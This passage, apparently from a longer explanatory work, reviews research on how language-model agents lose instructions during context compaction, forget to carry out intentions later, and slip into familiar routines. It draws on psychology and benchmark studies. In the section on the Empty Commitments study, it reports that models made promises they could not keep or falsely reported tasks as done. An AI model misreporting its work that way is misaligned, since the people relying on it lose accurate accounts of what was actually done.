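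Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, go further with a harness that has no summariser and never removes anything the user wrote. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action, and notes which explorations each action relied on. When space runs short, a fixed procedure removes the oldest actions first, on the grounds that their effects are already in the files. In their demonstration, an agent completed 89 tasks in one session of 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with doing each task separately.

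This order suits a coding agent better than one that pays invoices, because an edited file shows that the edit took place, but a folder of invoices doesn't show which ones the agent has paid. In the removal experiment, Qwen3-8B became far more likely to repeat its latest call when it lost the record of that call. A payment agent should therefore keep its record of payments until the end of the job, or check with the bank before each payment.

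### Testing a handover note

Hospitals and control rooms often use handover notes with fixed headings, so that the person leaving doesn't have to work out each time what the next person will need. Summaries for agents often have headings too. These may help, but the model can still fail to fill in a heading for constraints, as happened with summaries in OpenCode.

Researchers can test a summary by having an agent continue from the same point twice, once with the summary and once with the original history, and comparing what happens. A hospital can't test a handover note this way, because the same nurse can't start the same shift twice.

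Min and colleagues used such comparisons to improve the instructions for writing summaries. They generated three summaries at each of 12 compaction points and counted the blocked and repeated actions that followed. They then gave a model the best and worst summary from each point and had it propose new instructions. The version that did best in further tests raised MiniMax-M3's success rate on the test tasks from 71.4% to 77.1%. The same instructions raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate with its own summaries from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it reached with its full history.

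Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, build the comparison into training. Let *h* be the full history, *h̃* the compacted version, and π the probabilities that the model gives to its possible next words. Their measure of the damage done by a summary is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*D*( π(·|*h̃*) ‖ π(·|*h*) )

The divergence is zero when the summary leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Training rewards summaries that keep the divergence low over the steps that follow. It also teaches the agent to act after a summary as it would have acted with the full history. With this training, the small model Qwen3.5-4B solved 4.6 percentage points more of the web research tasks and 4.3 points more of the programming tasks than when trained on success alone, and it made fewer tool calls.

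*Slipstream* makes a similar check while the agent is working. Chen and colleagues found that testing each summary this way raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. Only two to four steps were available for comparison on average, but that was usually enough. In web research, 97% of the errors caused by a bad summary first appeared in the next step, and in programming 88% had appeared by the third step.

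A rule may have no effect for much longer than that. Suppose compaction comes after the invoice agent has paid invoice 3, and the summary leaves out Norbury Print. The omission would make no difference until invoice 9, so checking the summary against the next few payments would not reveal it. A short test of this kind can show that the agent still has its place, but not that the summary has kept the owner's rules, which need a separate list.

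## Skipped steps and forgotten intentions

The invoice agent that pays all twelve suppliers but never emails the accountant afterwards may have kept its place and recorded every payment accurately. Sending the email involves what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at a certain later time or when a certain event occurs. In 2026 several research groups tested language models for a similar ability. The models often failed to act on information they could repeat when asked, and some also acted on intentions that were not yet due or no longer applied.

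### Remembering to act later

Someone who forgets to post a letter usually remembers it as soon as anyone mentions it, so their retrospective memory, the recall of past information, is fine. According to *Prospective Memory Task*, an entry in the HED Task Catalog of psychology experiments, the hard part is remembering the intention at the right moment without a prompt.

Kliegel and colleagues (2002) divide prospective memory into four phases: forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it when the moment comes, and executing it. For the accountant's email, the agent forms the intention when it reads the owner's instruction and retains it while paying invoices. It should initiate the intention after the twelfth payment and execute it by calling the email tool. If any phase fails, the accountant doesn't get the email.

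An intention's cue is the event or time at which it should be carried out. The twelfth payment is an event cue. If the owner had asked for the email to be sent at four o'clock on Friday, that would be a time cue. Time cues tend to be harder for people because often nothing happens at that time to remind them, so they have to remember to check the clock.

*Normal Aging and Prospective Memory* (Einstein and McDaniel, 1990) introduced the standard laboratory test of prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention. While memorising short lists of words, participants had to press a key whenever a particular word appeared, without being reminded. The psychologists measured how often they did so. Older adults did about as well as younger ones, although they often do worse on recall tests. In the version with a time cue, people have to press a key every few minutes, and researchers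 can also count how often they check the clock.

Psychologists disagree about how people notice the cue. Smith (2003), in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*, had people judge whether strings of letters were words. Those who were also waiting for a cue were slower, even when no cue appeared. Smith concluded that acting on an intention always takes some attention beforehand, because people have to be prepared for the cue.

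McDaniel and Einstein (2000) argue that people sometimes monitor for the cue, but that the cue can also bring the intention to mind by itself. In this multiprocess view, much depends on whether the ongoing task already makes people attend to the cue. Someone judging whether strings are words will read "tiger" anyway, so an intention attached to that word may come back without effort. But people rating how pleasant words are have no reason to notice the syllable "tor", so they must watch for it, and their ratings slow down more. The people who kept pressing Q after their task had ended fit this view better than Smith's, since they had no reason to keep watching.

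### When the last step goes missing

People are especially likely to forget a step that comes after they get what they want. They take their photocopies and leave the original on the glass, or take their money and leave the card, which is why many cash machines return the card first. In *A Working Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, Byrne and Bovair (1997) studied these post-completion errors with a game in which players fired a spaceship's weapon and then had to switch off its tracking system. They proposed that the main goal keeps its remaining steps active in memory. Once the player has hit the target, the goal no longer does this, and the player is more likely to forget the last step, especially under a heavy memory load.

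The accountant's email comes at the same point in the invoice job. But the last step is also easy to skip for a reason unrelated to memory. An agent that overlooks a step halfway through can still do it in a later turn. If the agent messages the owner after the twelfth payment, the run ends and it has no later turn in which to send the email.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) comes close to testing language models for post-completion errors. The experiment used 90 writing requests, each with a formatting instruction, such as writing only in capitals or ending with an exact phrase. Three models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) followed the instruction 86% to 89% of the time. Mittal then added a second task to the same request, such as a trivia question, up to five arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% according to the abstract,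 but by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points in the detailed results.

Compliance seemed to fall most for instructions due at the end of the response. When one arithmetic problem was added, compliance with a required ending fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points for DeepSeek and not at all for the others. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, while a required ending becomes relevant only after hundreds of words about something else.

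This looks like a post-completion error, but the evidence is weak. There were only six instructions of each type. Mittal also counts JSON output among the end-of-response instructions, although that format applies to the whole reply. The required ending is also ambiguous when there are two tasks. A model could end its essay with the right phrase and then solve the arithmetic problem below it. The checking program would count this as a failure, even though the model had followed one reading of the instruction.

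A better test would give an agent the same step at different points in a job. The invoice agent could be asked to email the accountant after the sixth payment in some runs and after the twelfth in others, with the wording of the email and the length of the runs kept the same. If it forgot the later email more often, the completed goal would be a plausible cause.

### Answering a question and acting unprompted

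*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared retrospective and prospective memory in the same conversations. In one, a user in a taxi mentions that a cello is in the trunk because it wouldn't fit on the back seat. After talking about other things, the user says they have arrived. A good assistant would mention the cello without being asked. To test retrospective memory, the researchers instead ended the conversation by asking directly where the cello was.

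They then lengthened the conversations with unrelated dialogue. GPT-4o still answered the direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of context. But its rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90%, when it saw little more than the two relevant messages, to under 40%. The model evidently still had access to the information, so it had retained the intention but failed to initiate it.

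Newer models do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort gave the reminder 98% of the time in the original conversations, which averaged about 2,500 tokens, and 93% of the time at 40,000 tokens. But the researchers also tested conversations in which the model should stay silent, because the driver had already reminded the user about the cello or because the user's plan no longer broke a rule they had set themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct responses in the original conversations.

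| Model | Reminder due | Reminder due, with another request | Silence right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.8 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

The model that was best at reminding still spoke up more than half the time when it should have kept quiet. An unneeded reminder about a cello does little harm, but an agent that makes unneeded payments could do a lot. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with tools on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. The tasks don't involve delayed intentions, so the results show only that agents have difficulty holding back more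 generally.

The middle column shows the effect of a competing request. In the cello conversation, for example, the user announced their arrival and asked about buying flowers in the same message. All five models gave the reminder less often when the last message contained a competing request, and GPT-4o's rate fell by about two thirds. An agent in the middle of a job nearly always has a similar competing demand, because it has a next step to take.

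At 100,000 tokens, GPT-4o still objected about 90% of the time when a request went against a user's earlier resolution, such as ordering an 85-dollar sushi platter after swearing off takeaway orders over 50 dollars. The later message almost always shared words with the earlier one in these cases, whereas at least 94% of the message pairs had no content words in common in the categories where GPT-4o's performance dropped sharply.

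This resembles the multiprocess view, in which only some cues bring an intention back by themselves. It also suggests that the two duties in the invoice job differ in difficulty. Invoice 9 has Norbury Print's name on it, so the agent sees a reminder of the approval rule when it needs one. The bank's confirmation of the twelfth payment doesn't mention the accountant, so it provides no such reminder.

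A demanding ongoing task makes people worse at prospective memory, and Zhang and colleagues tested for the same effect in the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. They had the model solve a competition mathematics problem between the first message and the cue to give a reminder. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took around 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and 40% after those that took around 50,000. They suggest that the reminder rate measures the model's spare capacity, because among runs with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the rate was 47.1% when the model had solved the problem and 37.8% when it hadn't. But there were only 272 solved and 143 unsolved runs, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. The evidence that more intervening text makes a reminder less likely is much stronger.

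### Forgetting, or misjudging what the user wants

A user who says that their cello is in the trunk has not asked for a reminder. A model that doesn't give one may have connected the two messages and decided that the user didn't need it. In that case, the low scores would reflect poor guesses about what people want rather than memory failures.

The models had standing instructions to watch for things such as objects left behind and approaching deadlines, and to speak up rather than let the user forget. When GPT-4.1 saw only the two relevant messages, it gave the right reminder in every scenario. In the full conversations, it gave the reminder in 57.4% of the cases about things like forgotten objects. The user's wishes were the same in both versions, so the conversation between the two messages must have caused the drop.

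Other results support the objection. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user asked for a heads-up, GPT-4.1's rate in those cases rose from 57.4% to 100%. When they told GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance, its rate of reminders on a sample of the tests rose from 60% to 88%, but its rate of correct silences fell from 88% to 53%. A model's score therefore depends partly on how readily it speaks up, which instructions can change without improving its memory.

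But willingness doesn't explain every failure. When the user had explicitly asked for a reminder and the context was 40,000 tokens long, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder in 80.6% of those cases, but in only 40.7% when the user's last message also contained another request. Misjudging the user's wishes probably explains many failures in short conversations, while in long or busy ones the model often fails to connect the cue with the intention. The invoice agent's failure is of the second kind, since the owner explicitly asked for the email.

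### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) avoids most of this ambiguity by telling the agent to carry out its tasks. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to test prospective memory. The agent plays through seven days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, chooses one of three ways to continue, and may also pick actions from a menu that mixes pending tasks with decoys. The agent has 81 tasks to carry out, and the scenario reschedules some of them along the way.

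The agent doesn't automatically see the time, so it has to check a clock. It also has to check ten other channels, such as email and parcel tracking, for cues that don't appear in the scene. One task might be due at 11:50, and another when a form appears on a website.

The score has to penalise missed actions as well as wrong ones. If *h* is the number of due actions the agent takes, *f* the number of actions it takes that are not due, and *m* the number of due actions it misses, then

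F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*)

Suppose an agent should send a budget note, respond to a rescheduled call and check in with a manager. If it does only the first two, it has two hits, no false alarms and one miss, so F1 = 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. If its only actions are sending the budget note and watering a plant that doesn't need it, it has one hit, one false alarm and two misses, so F1 = 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. The benchmark totals hits, false alarms and misses over the whole week before calculating the score.

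The paper's abstract attributes the best result, 65.1%, to a GPT-5.4 agent. But in the detailed results, 65.1% is the average of eight models in a setup where the agent could choose to receive periodic prompts. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup. Without any help, the eight models averaged 60.0%, ranging from 42.0% for the small Qwen3-8B to 78.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Without help, the agents seldom looked for cues. They made 106 checks across the eight runs, or about 13 per simulated week, although 26 of the tasks depended on the time. They carried out 46.4% of the tasks that required checking the clock, and no more than 12.5% of those that depended on any other hidden channel. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the library's notices. People have the same difficulty with time cues, and the agents seem to lack the monitoring that Smith describes.

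Checking more often isn't enough, however. In another setup, three specialised agents advised a coordinator, and the eight teams made a total of 1,661 checks. Their average score was only 45.2%, and they carried out 10.7% of the tasks announced on an earlier day, compared with 44.6% for single agents without help. The teams had more evidence but made worse decisions about what to do.

The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because its menu keeps the pending tasks in view. An agent that reads "Take antibiotic at breakfast" while making breakfast doesn't have to remember that it intended to do so. The scores are therefore mainly evidence about timing, and the invoice agent, which has no menu listing the accountant's email, could do worse. The benchmark's instructions also allow agents to act when unsure, which may encourage false alarms.

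### What reminders do for an agent

Liu and Gabriel tried two aids on agents that people also use, lists and alarms. The list was a to-do ledger of up to five pending tasks, which the agent rewrote at every step. The alarms were prompts, sent at regular intervals, that listed channels that might be worth checking. In one version the agent could switch the prompts on or off, and in two others they came automatically every 60 or 30 simulated minutes.

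The table compares these setups. The eight models had 648 due actions in total, and the number they took can be calculated from the pooled scores and false-alarm counts.

| Setup | Due actions taken (approx.) | False alarms | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 358 | 199 | 60.0% |
| To-do ledger | 358 | 134 | 62.8% |
| Optional prompts | 398 | 178 | 65.1% |
| Prompts every 60 minutes | 378 | 422 | 56.6% |
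| Prompts every 30 minutes | 394 | 489 | 57.8% |

The ledger cut false alarms, in which agents acted at the wrong time, by a third, but it didn't help them carry out more of their tasks. This makes sense because the menu already showed the tasks, while the ledger recorded when each one was due.

The fixed prompts increased hits but more than doubled false alarms. They indicated where to look but not what to do, and the models may have taken a prompt as a sign that something was due. The study didn't test this explanation.

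Optional prompts have the best average, but their lead over the ledger depends on one model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 71.9% with optional prompts and 47.8% with the ledger. The other seven models averaged 64.1% with optional prompts and 65.0% with the ledger. Since each model ran only once in each setup, the study gives no good reason to prefer either.

Mittal reports a more encouraging result for reminders. Compliance with a formatting instruction was between 90% and 100% when the request began by labelling the instruction as important and ended with a reminder to follow it. But these requests also dropped the original writing task, so the models had less to do and the instruction clearly applied to the whole reply. In another experiment with up to five formatting instructions per request, the closing reminder raised compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average, and lowered it in some conditions.

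Where an agent keeps its notes also matters. Many memory systems store past messages outside the context and retrieve those that resemble the current one. This works poorly for intentions, because an intention often has nothing in common with its cue. In one *TriggerBench* conversation, a user mentioned a yearly anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 and later, while sorting photographs, asked for the time. It was 4:35. Three such systems retrieved notes about photography and only told the user the time. A fourth had copied the toast into a short list that was always in the context, and it gave the reminder.

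To act at a set time, an agent also needs something to start it running then. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, point out that a chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow won't run again until the user writes. They gave models 293 requests, such as to remind the user to pay the rent in the morning. Without tools or information about when they would run, four small open models made a promise they couldn't keep or falsely reported the job done in 45.9% of replies. Under the same conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, but it also judged the replies.

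All five models sometimes promised to do something later but never called the tool that would make it happen, even when they had suitable tools. Explaining to the small models when they could run nearly halved their failures where no tool could help, but made no difference where they had a scheduler. A person who says "I'll remind you" might remember the next day, but unless an agent calls the scheduler, nothing will happen at the promised time, however good its memory.

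*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of waking an agent during jobs that lasted several simulated weeks. In one, the agent decided how long to sleep after each piece of work, and in another, the harness woke it on a schedule that the agent could change. Scheduled waking worked better on two jobs that required a web browser, where agents that set their own sleep sometimes missed whole days. It worked worse on a forecasting job, where agents on a schedule woke most often and repeatedly pushed their forecasts towards a confident yes or no. Like the fixed prompts in *PM-Bench*, scheduled waking can lead an agent to act when nothing needs doing.

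The owner of the invoice agent could therefore reasonably set an alarm for Friday at four, provided the alarm message includes the task that is due. An hourly reminder to check for unfinished tasks might lead the agent to email the accountant several times.

### If-then plans

People can also improve their prospective memory with if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. Such a plan names both the cue and the action, as in "When I have paid the last invoice, I will email the accountant." The usual explanation is that the plan links the cue to the action in advance, so the cue can trigger the action with little further thought. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which means that the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without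 one. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome. Many of these tests concern goals such as exercising, where people may lack motivation as well as memory.

GPT-4.1 jumped from 57.4% to 100% with an explicit request, but that request differed from an if-then plan. It told the model that the user wanted a reminder, whereas people who make an if-then plan already have the goal and use the plan to link it to a particular cue. The researchers deliberately left that link out. The user asked for a heads-up if they seemed to have forgotten, without saying when or where that might happen. The gain therefore comes from stating the intention clearly, and whether naming a cue would help further is an open question.

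The explicit request also had less effect in other categories. For deadlines, it raised the rate of reminders from 58.7% to 81.1%, and in two other categories the rate was already above 96%. In the category with the largest gain, the rate at which the model correctly stayed silent fell from 82.4% to 73.2%, so here too it spoke more often when it shouldn't have.

Another variation is a little closer to making a plan. In the main tests, the models read conversations in which the assistant's replies were already written. When GPT-4o instead wrote its own reply to the message about the cello or its equivalent, it was more likely to give the reminder later. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the finding that people remember words better when they have produced the words themselves. A simpler explanation is that the reply repeated or spelled out the important fact, which gave the model a second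 and perhaps clearer record to work from.

An if-then plan would be easy to test on the invoice agent. Before the first payment, the agent could write in its notes that when the bank sends the twelfth confirmation, it must email the accountant. In other runs, it could just copy out the owner's instruction. Comparing the two sets of runs would separate the effect of naming the cue from the effect of writing anything down.

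### Keeping a list of pending intentions

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most elaborate remedy so far, PRO-MEMORY, which is modelled on the four phases of prospective memory in people. It makes extra calls to the agent's own language model to keep a list of pending intentions and determine when each is due.

1. **Formation.** When new text arrives, the model looks for anything the user will want done later. For each intention it records the goal, the condition for acting if the user gave one, whether the goal is a single or a recurring one, and where in the history it came from.
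2. **Maintenance.** The intention stays on the list even if nobody mentions it again. If the user changes the date, the system adds the new message to the record as evidence and leaves the original goal as it was.
3. **Initiation.** At each step the model examines up to eight intentions that the latest event might affect. It compares the original evidence for each with the current situation and decides whether to act, look something up or wait. It can also decide that the goal has already been met or that the user has withdrawn it.
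4. **Enactment.** The agent proposes its own actions as usual. The system adds any that the pending intentions call for, reviews the combined list and sends the approved actions. It then updates the list of intentions to match what it actually sent.

A rule then removes a one-time intention from the list once the system has issued its action, so the intention can't trigger that action again. If the system proposed the action but didn't send it, the intention stays pending. Recurring intentions stay on the list after each occasion. The rule is meant to prevent the error made by the people who kept pressing Q.

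On *PM-Bench*, PRO-MEMORY raised the average score of five models from 47.9% to 73.2%. Part of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, false alarms fell from 18 to 8, while the number of tasks the agent carried out on time rose from 35 to 57 out of 81. In one case, the user scheduled a call to an insurance desk and later cancelled it. Two rival memory systems proposed the call too early, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation, while PRO-MEMORY did neither.

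PRO-MEMORY's advantage over the best rival is much smaller. That rival uses a second agent to watch the first and decide when to remind it. It averaged 69.5% and did slightly better than PRO-MEMORY on one of the five models. The comparison was uneven, because with the two Claude models PRO-MEMORY received feedback from the benchmark's scorer after each simulated day and its rivals didn't. In repeated runs with three models, PRO-MEMORY's average lead over the best rival was 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 without it.

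Bei and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. When the system discarded all pending intentions at each new event, the two Claude models lost only about 2 points, even though the system was built to retain intentions. The agent could still find pending tasks through the benchmark's menu and its ordinary context. When the system consulted the most recent messages instead of the original evidence for each intention, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 8.5 points and its false alarms more than doubled. Switching off the retirement rule increased false alarms for both models. On this benchmark, the system's record of when and whether to act seems to matter more than its record that there is something to do.

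The retirement rule has a weakness, which its designers acknowledge, because an agent can send an action without achieving its goal. If the invoice agent emails the accountant and the message bounces, PRO-MEMORY has already removed the intention from its list. The agent would need to form a new intention from the bounce notice, if it is still running when the notice arrives. For emails and payments, it would be safer to retire the intention only after the mail server or the bank confirms the result.

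## Falling back on a familiar routine

A capture error differs from a simple omission because the person carries out a different, familiar task, and does it well. For example, someone who meant to buy fish on the way home makes their usual drive without stopping. An agent would do something similar if it handled an unusual invoice the same way as all the others. It could have picked up the habit in training or from earlier steps of the same job.

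### When a habit takes over

Norman defines capture as a slip in which a person begins one sequence of actions and a similar one, which they perform more often or know better, takes control. His example comes from the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 of absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and got into bed. Changing for dinner and going to bed both begin with undressing, and the slip happens when the next steps differ.

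Reason found that a routine is more likely to intrude if the person has performed it often and recently, and if their mind is on something else. One man was going through his back porch to fetch his car when he stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket. Cooper and Shallice (2000) report in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* that people in Reason's studies rated their own distraction at the time of a slip at a median of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

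Capture may not require distraction, though. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* includes as an example a phone filling in a familiar email address instead of the one the user wanted. A phone can't be distracted, so frequency alone can produce something that looks like capture.

Norman lists capture separately from forgetting an intention. The person staring into the refrigerator has lost an intention without another routine replacing it. Coming home without the fish involved both slips, since the usual route took over only because the schema for the unusual turn was too weak. The two best-known computer models of these slips differ on whether a habit displaces an intact intention or takes over after the intention has faded.

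### Schemas that compete

Cooper and Shallice turned Norman and Shallice's theory into a program that makes instant coffee on a simulated hospital breakfast tray. They hand-coded its knowledge as a network of schemas, such as "add sugar from bowl". Each schema has subgoals, such as having a spoon in hand.

Every schema has an activation between 0 and 1, with a resting level of 0.1, which the program adjusts on each cycle. A selected schema higher in the network raises it, and so do suitable objects on the tray. The schema also raises its own activation, rival schemas lower it, and a little random noise prevents ties. Two schemas are rivals if they serve the same goal or share a subgoal, such as adding sugar from the bowl and adding it from a packet. When a schema's activation passes 0.6, the program selects that schema, which then begins to excite the schemas below it. Selecting a schema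 at the lowest level triggers an action, such as picking up the spoon. In a typical run, the program takes twelve actions in a sensible order.

The program makes errors when these influences are out of balance, which Cooper and Shallice attribute to stress, fatigue or a second task. If objects have too much influence, the program picks things up and puts them down for no purpose. If schemas support themselves too strongly, the wrong one can take control. In the example of a capture error, the program drank from the sugar bowl before it had made the coffee. Excessive self-support can also make it add sugar from the bowl and then twice from a packet. When higher schemas and objects had less influence, the program opened the milk carton and put it down without pouring.

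Drinking from a sugar bowl is a poor example of capture, because hardly anyone has a well-practised routine for it. The program also gives every schema the same threshold, although Norman and Shallice suggested that practice might lower a schema's threshold. The simulation therefore shows how one schema can override another, but not that the more practised schema tends to override the less practised one.

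On this account, attention strengthens the intended schema against the competing habit, so people should be able to avoid slipping into the habit by concentrating at the point where the two routines diverge.

### A network that learned to make coffee and tea

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, built no schemas at all. They used a small neural network whose inputs describe the object it is looking at and the object it is holding. Each output stands for an action. Between them are 50 hidden units, and the activation of unit *j* is

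*a*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ))

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, which feeds into unit *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The hidden units also receive their own activations from the previous step, so their pattern of activation can carry a record of what the network has been doing.

The researchers trained the network on correct sequences for making coffee (37 steps in the version they print) and tea (20 steps). At each step the network predicted the next action, and training adjusted its connections to reduce its errors. It then completed 300 test runs without a mistake. In 200 of them, an extra input indicated which drink to make, but only at the first step, so the network had to keep that information in its hidden units.

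Both tasks include adding sugar in exactly the same steps, but only coffee gets cream. While the network adds sugar, its hidden pattern differs slightly between the two drinks, and this difference determines whether it then puts down the spoon or turns to the cream.

Botvinick and Plaut imitated distraction by adding random noise to the hidden units after every step. With a little noise, most errors occurred between one part of the task and the next. They were usually complete, well-formed actions in the wrong place, such as adding sugar a second time. The most common error in tea making was adding cream.

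This model does show an effect of practice. The researchers retrained it with different mixtures of the two tasks and ran 500 noisy trials of making tea. The odds of adding cream were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common. The network puts down the spoon when its hidden pattern is close enough to the one for tea, and fetches the cream when it is close enough to the one for coffee. More coffee in training moves the switching point closer to the tea pattern, so a smaller disturbance is enough to cause the slip.

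The disturbance usually begins several steps before the slip. The network's patterns for "sugar already added" and "sugar not yet added" are most alike in the middle of adding cream, for example, so noise at that point can easily turn one into the other. The error becomes visible only when the network has to choose what to do next. When the researchers added noise at only one step, it caused many errors if that step was in the middle of a subtask but none if it was near the end.

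Botvinick and Bylsma tested this prediction by having people make coffee repeatedly, with frequent interruptions. The participants made more errors after an interruption in the middle of a subtask than after one at its end. This is good evidence that a distraction can cause an error even when it comes before the moment of choice.

### The dispute over schemas

Botvinick and Plaut argued that hierarchies of schemas are poorly suited to routines that vary. They imagined a waiter with three regular customers, one who takes no sugar, one who takes one spoonful and one who takes two. A single sugar-adding schema can't represent the different amounts, while separate schemas don't capture how much the routines have in common. A version of their network learned all three routines, with similar but distinct patterns of activity in its hidden units. They also objected that Cooper and Shallice's program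 needed different faults to explain omissions and repetitions.

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, defended the traditional view that schemas and goals help cause behaviour. In their reading, schemas and goals are only by-products in the network, at least in routine action. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critics had mistaken superficial details of the simulation for fundamental problems.

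*A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a thesis from Rice University, gives some support to the schema side. In two experiments, people readily adapted their routines to changed circumstances, and their choices depended on more than how often steps had occurred together. These results are hard to explain with a network that learned only from fixed sequences. They are less of a problem for learned systems in general, since language models can often follow instructions for tasks they have never seen.

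### What a language model shares with the network

Botvinick and Plaut's network is the closest thing in this research to a language model. Both learn from examples to predict what comes next, and neither contains hand-built schemas. Each produces a step, receives its result and produces another. If frequency affects both in the same way, a language model should tend to slip into actions that were common in its training, and those actions should look competent.

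However, the network and the agent keep track of their tasks very differently. The network receives its instruction once and has to preserve it in 50 numbers that change at every step. An agent's instruction stays in its context word for word, and the model can use it again before each action. Most language models choose their words with some randomness, but this happens after the model has processed the context and doesn't alter the instruction. Compaction can remove an instruction, but it does so all at once rather than gradually.

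The network also learns only during training, but a language model can also pick up a pattern from its context without changing its connections. Its two sources of habits loosely match Reason's conditions, with training supplying the frequent routines and the current run supplying the recent ones.

### Stock answers to altered problems

An old riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to explain because Monday is three days after Friday. The two versions are identical until near the end, like two routines that share their early steps.

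They gave nine models 30 such pairs, ten times each. The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In about half of their answers to the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there.

Another test links these errors to training. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This resembles the way extra practice at making coffee led the network to make more mistakes when making tea. However, the researchers could observe but not control how well each model had memorised each riddle, and well-known riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways.

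The researchers also tested 100 people, who showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. This doesn't show that people resist capture better, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The remaining answers came from people who had no memorized solution to fall back on. A fairer test would use people who know the originals by heart.

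Newer models have partly overcome the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops in accuracy between original and altered riddles, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest and got 91% of all its answers right. But Claude Opus 4.6, another 2026 model, also had one of the largest drops. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them detect the change.

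Earlier work suggests that reasoning does not always stop a model from falling back on a familiar solution. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 164 mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. One was a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growing population. Another puzzle included the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". A model treated the sentence as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

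To separate this behaviour from simple misreading, Jang and colleagues used a language model to check whether the opening paragraphs of each attempt took the altered conditions into account. They then calculated accuracy only for the attempts that did. The table compares the reasoning model QwQ-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

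| Measure (%) | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that took in the altered conditions | 75.6 | 81.8 |
| Correct answers among those attempts | 59.1 | 49.2 |
| Correct answers among all attempts | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The reasoning model took in the new conditions more often but was less likely to reach the right answer once it had. The accuracy figures have margins of error of about 7 or 8 points, so this comparison alone could be misleading, but a second set of problems showed a similar gap, 56.0% against 47.6%.

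To see where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers compared each paragraph of it with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy barely fell until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then it dropped sharply. In wrong answers, the reasoning grew closer to the familiar solution as it went on. This is a little like the network's gradual drift from tea towards coffee, except that it happens in text a person can read.

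Some of these failures are mistakes rather than capture errors. A model that treats a condition as a typo has formed a wrong plan, which is a mistake. It makes a slip only if it accepts the condition and then follows the old solution anyway. People usually make capture errors while thinking about something else, but these models were writing at length about the problem they got wrong. Telling a model to pay more attention may therefore not help, since more reasoning can give the familiar solution more chances to return.

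QwQ-32B is also a small model from early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a current agent overrides its instructions. The riddles and puzzles show that a model can fall back on stock answers it has learned well, but they don't involve tools or long jobs.

### Habits that form within a run

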